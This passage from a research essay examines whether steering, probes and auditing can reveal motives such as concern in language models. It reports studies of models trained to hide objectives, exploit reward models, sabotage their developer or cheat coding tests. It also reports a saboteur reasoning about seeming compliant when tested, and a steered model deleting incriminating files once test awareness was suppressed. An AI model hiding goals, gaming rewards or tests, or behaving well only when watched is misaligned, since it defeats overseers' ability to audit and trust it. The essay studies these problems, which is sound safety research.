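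A trained classifier then scored the steered replies from 0 to 2 on each component. In all three models, adding a component's vector raised that component's score but usually changed the others too. In Llama, the explorations vector raised the explorations score by 0.57 and lowered the emotional-reactions score by 0.225. In Qwen, the emotional-reactions vector raised the explorations score slightly more than it raised the emotional-reactions score.

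The vectors for emotional reactions and explorations were almost at right angles, with cosines of 0.08 to 0.13. The interpretations vector pointed partly away from both, with cosines of −0.25 to −0.32 and −0.45 to −0.53. If a single mechanism produced all three, their vectors should have pointed in roughly the same direction.

Some of this opposition came from the choice of replies. When Ha and colleagues balanced the Llama samples, so that replies with and without one component had equal scores on the other two, the two negative cosines shrank from about −0.4 to between −0.12 and −0.14. The interpretations vector was still nearly unrelated to the others. Speaking of "the empathy mechanism" in these models is therefore misleading, much as it was misleading to call oxytocin the mechanism of consolation in voles. Steering with one overall empathy vector may strengthen one component while weakening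 another.

These scores measure what a reply communicates, which may have little to do with anyone's distress. For example, when one person wrote about enjoying a rest on the grass, Mistral's steered reply agreed and praised the calming effects of nature, and its interpretations score rose from 0 to 2. A second judge, the model GPT-5-mini, gave the unsteered replies high scores for interpretation, and its scores changed little when the researchers added the vector at normal strength. No people rated the steered replies.

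The researchers also changed the models' empathy by telling them to play characters instead of steering them. Llama's emotional reactions fell by 0.55 when it played a cynical person, more than twice the drop from subtracting the vector. Across a range of characters, the three vectors together accounted for only about 3% of the average change in activations, measured by squared length. Three random directions would account for less than 0.1%, so the vectors' share is small but well above chance.

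The other 97% may be unrelated to empathy, since playing an engineer changes much besides warmth. But readings along the emotional-reactions vector moved little for most characters, even when the scores changed. Much of the change in warmth therefore seems to have had another cause. Controlling a behaviour with a vector doesn't show that the model normally controls it through that vector.

### Directions that work without being used

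Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this problem with a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes a number *x*, computes three hidden values from it and combines them:

hidden values = (*x*, 0, *x*)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = *x*

The third value carries the input to the output. The first value also copies the input but does not affect the output. The second value could affect the output, but it is always 0.

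Suppose the input is 1. Adding 2 to the second value changes the output from 1 to 5, so steering works. Yet the network never uses this value without steering. The value is already 0, so setting it to 0 changes nothing.

A different technique, activation patching, seems to avoid the problem because researchers take activations that the model produced in one run and copy them into another. For example, copying the second value from a run with input 5 into the run with input 1 has no effect, because the value is 0 in both. However, researchers can also copy along a direction that mixes several values.

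Take the direction halfway between the first and second values, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The reading along it is 1/√2 when the input is 1 and 5/√2 when the input is 5. Making up the difference adds 2 to each of the first two values:

(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

output = 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5

The output is now what it would be for an input of 5, although the third value, which normally determines it, is still 1. The first value carried the information about the input, and the second affected the output. Removing the mixed direction would not expose the mistake either, because it leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1) and an output of 0, the same output as removing the third value.

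Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and report a case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone. The right answer is Mary. The researchers copied in activations from a version with the names in the opposite order. Copying all the hidden activations in one layer increased the model's preference for the right name by 8%, while copying a single learned direction within that layer reduced it by 46.7%. Keeping only the part of the direction that could affect the layer's output shrank the reduction to 13.5%.

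In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as discoveries about how networks represent information. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because copying the direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. They argue that the test for illusions, which discards the part of a direction that can't affect the output, would reject directions that a network uses. When they applied the test to the third hidden value in the small network, the output reached 1.8 instead of 5.

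The figure of 1.8 comes from leaving the remaining part of the direction shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as the formula for patching requires, gives hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the third value passes the test. But the mixed direction passes too, because the part of it that affects the output points the same way. Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't identify the direction this network uses, though not for the reason they give. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in a network this small, since someone could redefine the hidden values so that the mixed direction became the one the network uses. They think the distinction is real in GPT-2, where redefining them this way would combine separate components of the model.

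Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing a direction's effect with the effect of copying the whole state. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. In the small network, copying the whole state raises the output by 4, of which the third value contributes 4, the mixed direction 4, and the one remaining direction −4. A part's effect can therefore match or exceed that of the whole when another part has the opposite effect, so a large effect doesn't show that the part represents the concept more cleanly.

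They also found that some training methods favour such parts. When they trained a direction to change a model's answer as much as possible, its effect just before the output was often far larger than the effect of copying everything, and in one small model it was three times as large. Training the direction to match the natural effect instead removed most of the excess. The empathy and emotion vectors are calculated from differences between averages, so this kind of training did not inflate them. But a researcher can exaggerate a direction's importance in much the same way by raising the steering strength until the behaviour changes.

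### Controls for a steering study

Drug researchers have long had to control for interventions that change behaviour for reasons other than the one they are testing. Most of these controls have a counterpart in steering.

| Steering control | Closest counterpart in drug studies | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions of the same length | Saline injections | Crediting the concept with the effect of any disturbance |
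| Unrelated tasks | Chocolate in the tube | Mistaking general damage or a general change for a specific one |
| Doses within the natural range | Several doses, including some near the body's own levels | Explaining normal behaviour by an effect that arises only under extreme doses |
| Removing the direction as well as adding it | Blocking or deleting a receptor | Assuming that the model uses every direction that can influence it |

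Saline is an imperfect match for a random direction because saline has no effect of its own in the brain, whereas adding a random direction disturbs the network. Cadile used random directions to check detection but reported no steering with them, so the 65.3% steering success rate in Qwen has no baseline. Kumar and colleagues used random directions only to judge how closely their own direction resembled the personas. Outperforming a random direction would still be a fairly low standard, since many random directions may have little effect on whatever the later layers respond to. A better test would add an equally long vector for another feature of the text, such as formality.

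Ha and colleagues tested the steered Llama on an unrelated task, predicting text from Wikipedia. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 8.04 to 8.29 when they added the emotional-reactions vector, and to 9.37 at twice the strength. The small rise at the lower strength doesn't show that the vector is selective, because a model can predict encyclopaedia articles well while agreeing with everything a user says. A study of concern would need a closer comparison, such as testing whether the vector makes the model equally warm when nobody needs help.

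Removal is easy to confuse with subtraction. Subtracting a fixed amount of a vector can push the reading far below anything that occurs naturally, whereas removing the vector takes away only the activity that is there. For a vector *v* of length 1, the two operations are:

subtraction: *h* − α*v*

removal: *h* − (*v* · *h*)*v*

In Ha and colleagues' experiments, subtracting the vectors lowered emotional reactions by 0.215 to 0.29, about two to three times as much as adding the same amount raised them. This suggests that the models' ordinary warmth depends on something along those directions, but removing them completely would test this more directly.

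A model might also stay just as empathic after researchers remove the direction because another part of the network took over. Makelov and colleagues mention earlier evidence that normally inactive components can do this, much as the voles born without oxytocin receptors may have compensated while growing up. Removal can also have an effect when the model does not use the direction, as in the small network, so researchers need to know which components produce the signal and which respond to it. Makelov and colleagues knew this for a direction in GPT-2 that represents the order of two names, because earlier researchers had traced the circuit. Neither Cadile nor Ha and colleagues traced a circuit for empathy.

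## Models whose motive is planted or depends on being tested

A method for detecting motives would be easier to trust if researchers had first tried it on subjects whose motives they knew. Hein and colleagues came close by inducing empathy or reciprocity in volunteers before scanning them. Researchers can't do the same with rats because nobody knows how to raise a rat that wants its cagemate's welfare but not its company.

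Researchers who work on language models have more control. They can train a model to pursue a chosen objective, then see whether investigators who don't know the objective can find it. They call such a model a model organism, after the animals biologists use in experiments. They can also suppress a model's evaluation awareness (its recognition that someone is testing it) and see whether the model still behaves well.

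### Hiding an objective and looking for it

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues set up a contest of this kind, which they call an auditing game. One group trained a model to have the objective of exploiting errors in the reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. Exploiting these errors can raise an answer's score without making the answer any better for the user. The group also trained the model to conceal this objective, and it appeared to be an ordinary helpful assistant.

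Four teams then investigated the model, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). One of the available tools was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into thousands of separate features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) says that teams identified the objective by inspecting the features that became active. With a sparse autoencoder, investigators can come across a concept they hadn't thought to look for, whereas researchers working on emotion vectors first chose a concept, such as "loving", and then looked for its direction.

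People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes AI agents that played it repeatedly, using conversation, a search of the training data and interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time. Agents tended to stick to their early ideas, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. That figure may overstate the agents' ability, because the researchers had also used this game to develop them.

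Interpretability and searching the training data were key to winning. In one investigation, an agent used interpretability to find signs that its target recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this with further checks. In a single conversation, advice to drink bottled water would probably have looked considerate.

Training data is less useful for identifying a motive that nobody planted. In the game, knowing what the model learned from its training was nearly enough to identify its motive. But if a developer rewards a model for kind replies, the records show only that the developer rewarded kindness. The model could be acting from concern, a wish for approval or no goal at all.

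### Success rates on 56 planted models

*AuditBench* extends the game to 56 versions of the model Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, each in four versions. They trained half the models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and half on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

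The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It made 16 attempts on each model with each tool, and an attempt succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behaviour. The table gives some of the success rates.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the target continue raw text | 58.0% |
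| Having the target write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the target's reply | 51.6% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools didn't examine the target model's internals. They depended on a helper model that wrote many varied prompts, and without it they did no better than conversation alone.

Tools that read or altered activations had mixed results. On models trained from documents, with the weaker training against confession, they averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for conversation alone. On models with the stronger training, they did slightly worse than conversation alone. They made a large difference for one version of the models that were sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation. Conversation alone exposed this in 1 of 16 attempts, compared with 8 for a sparse autoencoder and 14 for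 an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Two of the tools that relied on a helper model exposed it in 15.

These results don't contradict the earlier game, in which interpretability was key. The tools in *AuditBench* didn't include a search of the training data, and a more capable investigator might have made better use of the internal readings. One target cheated on programming tasks by writing code that worked only on the test cases. The sparse autoencoder produced features about competitive programming, which were a good clue, but the agent didn't use them and went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code.

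Honesty steering did harm for a different reason. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. A confession produced by steering is therefore weak evidence of a hidden motive.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) suggests that audits by conversation largely measure how readily a model reveals its bias. The researchers planted biases about race, gender and age in models for a clinical setting. The more often a model put its bias into words, the more often an auditor without internal access identified it (ρ = 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match in rank). Whether internal tools helped depended on the bias. All three tools made the race bias easier to identify, but steering made the age bias harder to identify.

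### Did the researchers plant a motive?

One behaviour in *AuditBench* sounds very much like concern. Sheshadri and colleagues describe it as caring strongly about animal welfare and withholding information from users who might harm animals. Conversation alone was enough to identify it in 60 of 64 attempts.

However, the researchers trained the model on examples or descriptions of the behaviour, and confirmed only that it behaved accordingly. Such training could teach a model to withhold the information without making it want any animal to be well. An investigator who reported that the model "cares about animals" would be counted as successful whether or not it did care.

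The same is true of a model that, in the researchers' description, secretly wants users to become attached to it. Its warm replies might serve that end, or training might have taught it a style of conversation that tends to create attachment. So these studies provide a known behaviour to calibrate against, and sometimes we also know what objective the designers of the training had in mind. That is an advantage over the animal experiments, but nobody has independently verified the models' motives.

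A game about concern would need models that give the same caring replies for different reasons. Researchers could reward one model for pleasing users and another for replies that later turn out to be good for them, then select conversations in which the two models answer alike. If a probe could tell the models apart in those conversations, and correctly predicted which would flatter a user when pleasing and helping conflicted, it would have detected something that wasn't apparent from the replies. Even then, the second model might value its score rather than the users.

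### Are planted objectives easier to find?

Planted objectives may also be unusually conspicuous inside a model. Most model organisms come from narrow fine-tuning, in which researchers take a finished model and train it further on a small range of material. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 such models. They ran 10,000 pieces of random text through each model before and after the extra training, and computed the average difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

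δ = average activation after training − average activation before

The differences reflected the subject of the training even though the text was unrelated to it. In a model trained on false facts about baking, δ corresponded to words such as "culinary". When the researchers added δ to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about baking methods. An agent with access to these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only converse with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

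Minder and colleagues suspect that the model overfits to its training material, which all shares a subject, and so learns to represent that subject whatever text it is given. If so, a tool that succeeds on model organisms may be detecting the narrowness of the training. They found that mixing ordinary text into the training mostly removed the traces, but sometimes the model then learned the intended behaviour less well.

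Szablewski and colleagues tested the objection more thoroughly with 61 small models, each of about a billion parameters. They planted three harmless quirks: the false baking facts, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that, for each quirk, nearly all the models displayed it about equally often. Otherwise, a model might be easier to interpret just because it displayed its quirk more often.

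The training method still greatly affected how easily the tools could find a quirk. The most realistic method, which blended the quirk into a stage of the model's normal training, usually gave activation oracles and steering some of their lowest scores. Mixing in unrelated text, the remedy that Minder and colleagues proposed, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons, it made the oracles much less accurate twice, made them much more accurate twice, and made no difference four times.

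The researchers also had models with a quirk write examples, then trained new models of a different design on them. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 16.3% of cases in the new models, compared with 41.1% in models that had acquired it directly. The examples were in another model's ordinary style, so training on them may have left fewer odd traces.

The objection is therefore largely right. A success rate on planted models can't be carried over to a model whose objective arose from its general training, and the rate there may well be lower. But quirks in such small models are very different from a pervasive motive, which might affect so many choices that investigators would find it more easily. Concern for users, if a model has any, would presumably be pervasive, because it would come from broad training and from the vast amount of human writing that already gives a base model its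 "loving" vector. None of the 61 models has a motive nearly that pervasive. The most successful tools also needed a copy of the model from before the quirk was planted, and there may be no suitable copy from before a model acquired concern.

### Good behaviour from a saboteur

An objective can be hard to recognise even in a model that openly acts on it. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each of these models and for each of two harmless ones. A human auditor who reviewed the results classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had usually detected the sabotage in individual transcripts,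 but it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of them.

In one transcript, an employee without authority ordered a saboteur to release another AI model outside the company. The saboteur reasoned that if this was a test, refusing would make it look compliant, which might give it more freedom to sabotage later. It looked up the employee's supposed authorisation, found none, and refused.

A trustworthy model would have given the same refusal. The researchers had good grounds for attributing this one to something other than good intentions, because they had trained the model to commit sabotage and could read its reasoning. They lack that background knowledge about an ordinary model, and its reasoning may never mention the test.

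### Suppressing the signs of a test

In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved very well in safety tests, and it often wrote that it was being tested. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being tested.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, released with the model, describes an experiment on whether the model's good behavior depended on suspecting a test. The researchers used 100 scenarios that tempted the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, the model said it suspected a test more than 80% of the time, and it never did what the scenarios tempted it to do. The researchers then identified directions in the model's internal activations that seemed to represent testing, fiction or fakery, and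 steered the model away from them one at a time.

Every direction reduced the model's remarks about being tested. Some also made it misbehave, with rates between 0 and 5% of scenarios for most directions and 8 to 9% at most. Ten random features, applied at the same strength as the sparse-autoencoder features, produced no misbehaviour. This control, which many steering studies lack, makes general disruption a much weaker explanation for the misbehaviour. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without steering.

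In one example, a company's files revealed that the model had been passing proprietary techniques to students. The unsteered model refused to delete the files and didn't mention a test. When researchers suppressed a testing direction, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. A representation of testing may therefore influence a model that never mentions testing, and someone reading only the transcripts would miss this.

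But the steered model deleted the files without any of the reasoning that usually precedes deletion. Anthropic suggests that it may have been carrying out every available action without considering the ethics, or that steering had impaired its reasoning. The random features make impaired reasoning less likely but don't rule it out, because the researchers matched their size only to the sparse-autoencoder features. The testing direction came from a pair of contrasting prompts, and the researchers had not standardised the size of those vectors. They had also tuned the strength of steering to produce the largest effects they could without making the model incoherent, so steering may have pushed the model's activations well outside their natural range.

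Another difficulty is that one of the chosen features represents fake or suspicious content and promotes the word "fraud". A model needs something like this feature to notice that a request is dishonest, whether or not the model is being tested. Suppressing it could make the model overlook the wrongdoing rather than reduce its awareness of being tested.

### Later models

The results for Claude Opus 4.6 are ambiguous in the same way. A review by the blogger thezvi, *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from an operator, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges that the model may be more open to misuse in real use than in tests. But it also suggests that wondering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which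 case it would also wonder this when dealing with a real criminal. Thezvi remarks that it shouldn't be very difficult to find out which explanation is right. One way would be to measure the model's representations of evaluation awareness during real attempts at misuse.

According to the same review, steering made Opus 4.6 talk less about being tested but had much less effect on its unspoken awareness of the test. If so, modest changes in behaviour under steering aren't very reassuring, because a model that still represents the test has as much reason as before to behave well for the test's sake.

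Suppression reportedly increased deceptive behaviour more sharply in Opus 4.7 than in any earlier generation, so the effect has not faded steadily in newer models. The critique *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness and relies too much on evaluators from the same model family, but grants that none of this shows the model to be unsafe. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model remarks on being tested significantly more than its predecessors and that its internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic calls the effects on behaviour so far "only modest".

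The experiments address one explanation other than concern, that the model behaves well because someone is testing it. The table shows what each explanation would predict if researchers could completely remove the model's awareness of the test and change nothing else.

| Why the model behaves well in a test | Prediction once it no longer recognises the test |
|---|---|
| It is being tested | Behaviour gets worse |
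| It wants the people affected to be well | No change |
| It wants the user's approval | Little change, since the user is still there |
| It is playing a well-behaved character | No change |
| It has learned to refuse certain kinds of request | No change |

A clear decline in good behaviour would show that being tested accounted for some of it. Without a decline, four explanations would remain, and the result would not favour concern over the other three. The table is also a simplification, because a model can have several reasons at once. When suppression raises misbehaviour from 0 to 8%, the model still behaves well in 92% of scenarios, and the experiment doesn't explain why.

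The scenarios are also poorly suited to detecting concern for others. They mostly offer the model a chance to benefit itself by doing wrong, so it behaves well simply by declining. Someone may decline to destroy evidence out of honesty, obedience or fear of punishment, without caring about anyone the evidence concerns. A hidden choice between a better and a worse medical appointment, made while the model's awareness of being tested is suppressed, would test concern more directly.

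### A network that plans

Researchers have shown fairly convincingly that one network's internal representations of the future guide its behaviour. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless move can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network learned by trial and error, without being given a model of how the game works.

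Bush and colleagues define a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

To look for plans, the researchers trained simple probes to predict, for each square, whether the player would later step onto it and from which direction. Other probes predicted whether a box would leave the square and which way it would go. Probes that read the network's activations did far better than probes that read the board itself, so the network had already computed much of what it was going to do. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

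The evidence for evaluation is less direct. In some puzzles the network began with an obvious but impossible route and replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made it wait five moves before starting, the predicted routes became more accurate during the wait, as expected if it was still improving its plan. The examples are striking, but they were selected, and the network could revise a route without ever comparing outcomes.

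To test whether the plans affected behaviour, the researchers built puzzles with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They steered the network by adding the probes' direction for "never" along the short route and their direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. The intervention counted as successful only if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. The ranges below cover the network's three layers, with 200 puzzles for each kind of route.

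| Route the researchers tried to change | Success with trained probes | Success with random probes of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| The player's | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| A box's | 56–81% | 4–32% |

Trained directions worked much more often than random ones, though random ones sometimes worked too. The researchers had indicated only the start of the new route, and the network produced the rest. During training, these representations also appeared at about the same time as the network's ability to benefit from extra thinking time.

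This is a stronger case than the empathy directions because the probes identified a specific prediction about the future, and altering it changed a long sequence of actions in the way the prediction implied. Pushing a model towards a warmer tone has no consequence that detailed to check.

The result also supports the claim that the network's actions are goal-directed, meaning they depend on an expected outcome, because the network found another way to the targets when its usual route seemed closed. But the researchers didn't run an equivalent of outcome devaluation, which would test whether the network still moves boxes to the targets after doing so has lost its value. The network might therefore plan routes to targets out of fixed habit, and be unable to give up the goal when reaching it is no longer worthwhile.

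Evidence of planning doesn't show concern for others, because planning can serve any end. A burglar and a paramedic may both plan a route through the same building. Sokoban contains nobody whose welfare could be the network's goal, and finding the same planning machinery in a language model would show only that the model can work towards a goal.

The method might still be useful for studying concern. Researchers could look for a model's prediction of how a user will fare after taking its advice, alter that prediction, and see whether the advice changes. In Sokoban, researchers knew where to look because each square of the board has a matching position in the network, but a language model has no such layout for a person's future. Researchers would also have to change the model's prediction of the user's welfare without changing its prediction of the user's approval, because a model that wanted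 only to be thanked would also withdraw advice it expected to go badly.

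## Where the comparison between brains and language models holds and fails

Giving a rat midazolam and subtracting a vector from a model's activations are the same kind of experiment and need many of the same controls. But to infer a motive from a mechanism, researchers also need to know where the mechanism came from and what else the subject might be trying to achieve. Rats and models differ a great deal in both respects.

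### Shared ancestry and imitation

Humans and voles inherited the anterior cingulate cortex and the oxytocin receptor from a common ancestor. People can say that another person's pain troubles them, and the vole's cingulate responds in a similar situation, so the region probably has a related function in both species.

Common descent supports some comparisons between voles and people better than others. A bat's wing and a human hand come from the same ancestral limb, but only the wing is used for flight. Similarly, voles and people may both have inherited emotional contagion, while concern for another's welfare may have arisen later and only in some species. Shared ancestry therefore makes it more likely that a vole becomes distressed when its partner is distressed, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the vole wants its partner to be well.

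Language models, by contrast, resemble people because they learned from human writing. Sofroniew and colleagues compared their emotion vectors with human ratings of 45 emotions. The main dimension along which the vectors varied closely matched how pleasant people consider each emotion (r = 0.81), and another matched its intensity (r = 0.66). The researchers think such parallels probably reflect the training text, since the model has no evolved circuitry for emotion. Agreement between the model and people is therefore less convincing than it would be if the model had not learned from human writing.

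Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch describe the "gaming problem" in an essay carried by York University's news site YFile (2023). A system trained on human data can reproduce the outward signs of a mental state without having the state, and the signs then stop being evidence for it. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Their example is a robotic patient, built at Imperial College London to train doctors, that responds to pressure with a pained facial expression. The same expression on a person would be good evidence of pain.

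Andrews and Birch imagine a system that aims to maximise user satisfaction and learns that users are happier when they believe it is sentient. This gives the system a reason to seem sentient. The problem applies equally to motives, because the system would have just as good a reason to seem concerned for them. In the IEEE Spectrum interview *Worry About Sentient AI*, Birch says that researchers who study a mouse needn't worry that it knows what humans find persuasive.

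One reply is that imitation can lead to real concern. Children learn to comfort others partly by copying adults, and nobody concludes from this that their concern is fake when they grow up. This is a good answer to the claim that a model trained on human text couldn't have concern. But it isn't evidence that any model does, because a model that imitates human text would produce caring words whether or not it had concern.

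Andrews and Birch recommend looking for deep features of a system's architecture that the system cannot game. Looking inside a model partly follows this advice, but a representation of caring isn't such a feature. It would help a model predict what caring characters will say next, so we would expect to find one even if the model were only imitating them. It would be more informative to learn whether the model uses a representation of the user's welfare to choose between actions.

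Andrews and Birch point out that shared ancestry also has a drawback. Mammals may all have inherited consciousness from a single origin, so comparing them can't show which features are essential to it and which are incidental. They would rather study octopuses, bees and other distant relatives, in which sentience may have evolved separately, as vision has at least 40 times. The counterpart in AI would be a network that learned without human text, as the Sokoban network did. If agents trained this way in a simulated world came to protect one another even when doing so harmed them, imitation of people couldn't explain it.

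### Whose state does the intervention change?

Midazolam given to the free rat calms only that rat. Steering a model with an emotion vector is less selective, because the vector can represent the emotion of the Assistant, the user or anyone else in the text. It is more like sedating both rats. If the free rat then left the door shut, researchers couldn't tell whether it had stopped caring or the trapped rat had stopped looking distressed.

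However, the model does represent which person feels which emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 passages in which two people had different emotions, each followed by a statement that mentioned both people again. When the text returned to one of them, the vector for that person's emotion became active in the later layers, while activation of the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. Researchers could therefore try to alter the link between a person and an emotion instead of the emotion itself.

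David Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a method that might help. Feng and colleagues trained separate probes for names and countries, then another to determine which name went with which country. Together, the probes could recover the statement that Greg lives in Italy, not just the separate ideas of Greg and Italy. A similar probe for "the Assistant wants the user to recover" would answer much of the objection about ownership, but nobody seems to have built one.

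### Does a motive have to last?

Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in Claude Sonnet 4.5, only emotion concepts that became active when they were relevant. This would be strong evidence against grief, which persists even when the conversation changes subject. But a motive can persist while inactive, just as a father still wants his daughter to be safe while he is asleep.

Chalmers distinguishes between occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, and dispositional ones, which are usually inactive but can be activated. He suggests that a neural network's activations encode its occurrent attitudes and its weights encode its dispositional ones. A model could therefore have a motive without continuous activity corresponding to it. Its weights normally stay the same from one conversation to the next, so in this respect its motives could be steadier than a rat's.

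The model would still need to recall the motive reliably, so that the user's welfare influenced every choice that affected it. Suppose a user mentions that she has recently stopped drinking, spends two hours planning a trip with the model, then asks where to go on her last evening. If the model recommends a wine bar, it may have lost track of what she said. But if it can repeat the fact when asked and still often makes such recommendations, its earlier sympathy probably depended on the emotional language it was responding to at the time.

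Birch has also argued that a language model cannot be a persisting interlocutor, a single partner who lasts through the conversation. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes this. The answer matters to anyone who considers a model a friend, but it matters less to whether a model can be concerned for someone, because a motive only has to last, or keep returning, for as long as it takes to act on it. A paramedic, for example, can want a stranger to live without having met him before or expecting to see him again.

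### The rivals to concern are different

Researchers studying why rats help find relief of personal distress the hardest explanation to separate from concern. To copy the midazolam experiment in a language model, researchers would subtract the model's internal representation of "afraid" or "desperate" while a user described an emergency, then see whether the model still helped.

Copying the drug test by suppressing a model's "afraid" activity would not reveal why it helps. If the model kept helping, it could be acting from concern or seeking approval. If it stopped, it might have failed to register the danger, since "afraid" activity rises with the size of an overdose. There is also little reason to think that a model has an unpleasant state of its own to escape from. It may have picked up the human habit of helping in order to feel better from its training text, but approval is the more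 pressing alternative to concern because developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers.

Approval is more like the company a rat seeks, since the helper gets both from the one it helps. Ruzal and colleagues' test with the divider, which took away the reward of company, is therefore the better experiment to copy. The equivalent for a model is a hidden choice, like the one between two medical appointments.

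Developers may reward a model for kind replies during training without making it seek reward. Similarly, a child whose parents praise her for sharing may go on to share for the praise, because she likes her friends to have things, or out of habit. Praise helped produce the behaviour in every case, but it is her motive only if she shares in order to get it. To find out whether a model is seeking reward, researchers need situations in which the highest-scoring reply is not the most helpful one.

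### Exact interventions on a system nobody fully understands

Experiments on models can be more precise than experiments on animals. Midazolam spread through the rats' whole brains, whereas a researcher with a model's weights can change a single layer by an exact amount and record every activation. The researcher can also run the same conversation again, but can't return a rat to the exact state it was in before a trial.

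Chalmers relates this to a problem that the philosopher David Lewis posed in 1974. Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked how anyone could work out from those facts what Karl believes and wants. He didn't consider this a real-life task, because nobody knows that much about a person. Chalmers points out that researchers can know nearly all the corresponding facts about an AI system, including what it would do under different conditions.

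*How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a note from Luo Lab, a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, observes that researchers can inspect every component of a model but do not clearly understand the principles by which the components work together. For example, a researcher may know precisely how much of the "loving" vector she has added without knowing whether she has added affection, trust or a readiness to agree.

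Repeating an experiment on one model also shows less than it seems to, because a thousand runs are like a thousand tests of one rat. Another model may differ, as Dolphin differed from Phi-3 and Qwen in Cadile's experiments. But further experiments can reduce uncertainty about what an intervention means, and researchers can run many more of them on a model than on a brain.

### Training can change what a probe measures

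Developers can train a model in ways that change its internals while its replies stay the same, whereas nobody breeds rats to produce reassuring brain recordings. Suppose a company treats "desperate" activity as a warning sign and trains its model until a probe for that activity gives lower readings. The model may now be less prone to desperate behaviour, or it may represent desperation along a different direction that the probe misses.

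Training on outward behaviour could cause a similar problem. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that punishing a model for expressing negative emotions may leave the underlying representations intact and teach it to conceal them, and that this concealment could spread to other kinds of dishonesty. They found that the model they studied already represents characters who stay composed in situations that would normally make them angry, so it wouldn't have to learn the idea from scratch.

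Their own comparison of the base model with the finished one relied on the vectors keeping their meaning through later training. This assumption seems reasonable, because training shifted the readings in much the same way for neutral and difficult prompts (r = 0.90). But it may not hold for another model, especially one trained against the probe.

Brains change too, and the voles born without an oxytocin receptor may have found another way to bond. Researchers who work on models can at least save a copy at every stage of training, build new probes for each copy, and look for the point at which the probe readings and the behaviour diverged. They can also keep some probes out of training and use them only for testing. These methods are useful to a developer who wants to know the truth about its own model, but less useful to an outsider, who has to trust the developer's account of how it used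 the probes.

### Could the internals settle what a model wants?

Chalmers thinks a complete record of a model's activations could in principle reveal what the model wants. To identify desires in that record, researchers would need a theory of what makes an internal state a desire. Chalmers treats beliefs and desires as attitudes to propositions, such as the proposition that the user will recover. A system can expect that the user will recover, suppose it for the sake of argument or try to bring it about, and the proposition is a motive only in the last case. Finding the concepts "user" and "recover" in the activations does not show which attitude the system has.

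Researchers generally work out what an internal state represents from the information it carries or from how the system uses it. Probes rely mainly on information, since they detect activity that correlates with some feature of the world or the text. Steering experiments test how the system uses the state. Chalmers gives a rough principle for desire that also depends on use: a system wants an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true.

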